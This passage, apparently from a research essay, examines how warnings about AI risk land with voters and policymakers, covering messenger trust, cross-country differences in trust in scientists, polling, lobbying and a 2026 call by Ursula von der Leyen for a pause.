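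These questions are about companies, so the answers don't show whether people trust a university AI researcher less than a climatologist or a doctor. But they do cast doubt on the habit of citing the executives on the CAIS list first. A voter who distrusts Sam Altman may suspect a sales pitch, or she may be more alarmed because even he admits the danger. An experiment could test this by attributing the same warning to an executive, a professor at a public university and a researcher who had resigned.

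Trust in scientists also varies with the listener. Cologna and colleagues (2025) found that the links between trust and conservative politics, education and religiosity differ clearly between countries, and that people who favour hierarchies between social groups tend to trust scientists less. A credential that impresses one audience may therefore have little effect on another, even when both understand what it means.

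### From citizens to policymakers

Policymakers, like citizens, probably seldom ridicule warnings about AI risk. Wasil and García Martínez were rarely mocked either, and the sceptics they met raised many of the same objections as the dissenters in 2023. Most staffers and politicians knew no more about AI than an interested member of the public, so there was little reason to expect them to react very differently when they first heard the argument.

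Exact percentages from polls of voters may not apply to legislators, because groups that agree on policy can see the danger differently. Hatz and colleagues cite a comparison in which American voters and AI experts both favoured regulation, but the voters considered society-wide risks more likely and more harmful. A poll of voters can't show where legislators would fall between the two groups.

Polls can influence policymakers directly, though, because policymakers have to win elections. American officials in the climate webinar experiment responded more when they saw strong local support for action. Public concern about AI gives a legislator some protection against looking foolish, even if she has never thought about superintelligence. But she has less reason to spend time on the subject if her voters rank jobs and corruption higher. Corrupt officials were again the top fear in the Chapman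 survey.

The finding that the messenger hardly matters is the least safe to apply to policymakers. Participants in Brodeur's experiment read one short text and saw no rebuttal, while a legislator who takes up the warning will soon hear from lobbyists with experts of their own. European officials were also slightly more interested in the climate webinar when a scientist invited them, and the email experiment with state legislators did not vary the sender.

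Politicians, unlike survey respondents, also need to justify their opinions in public. In September 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, used her annual address to join the calls for a pause. According to Digi24, she argued that if the people developing the technology were clear about it, Europe should be too. Her public argument relied on the developers' views, though these may not be what convinced her.
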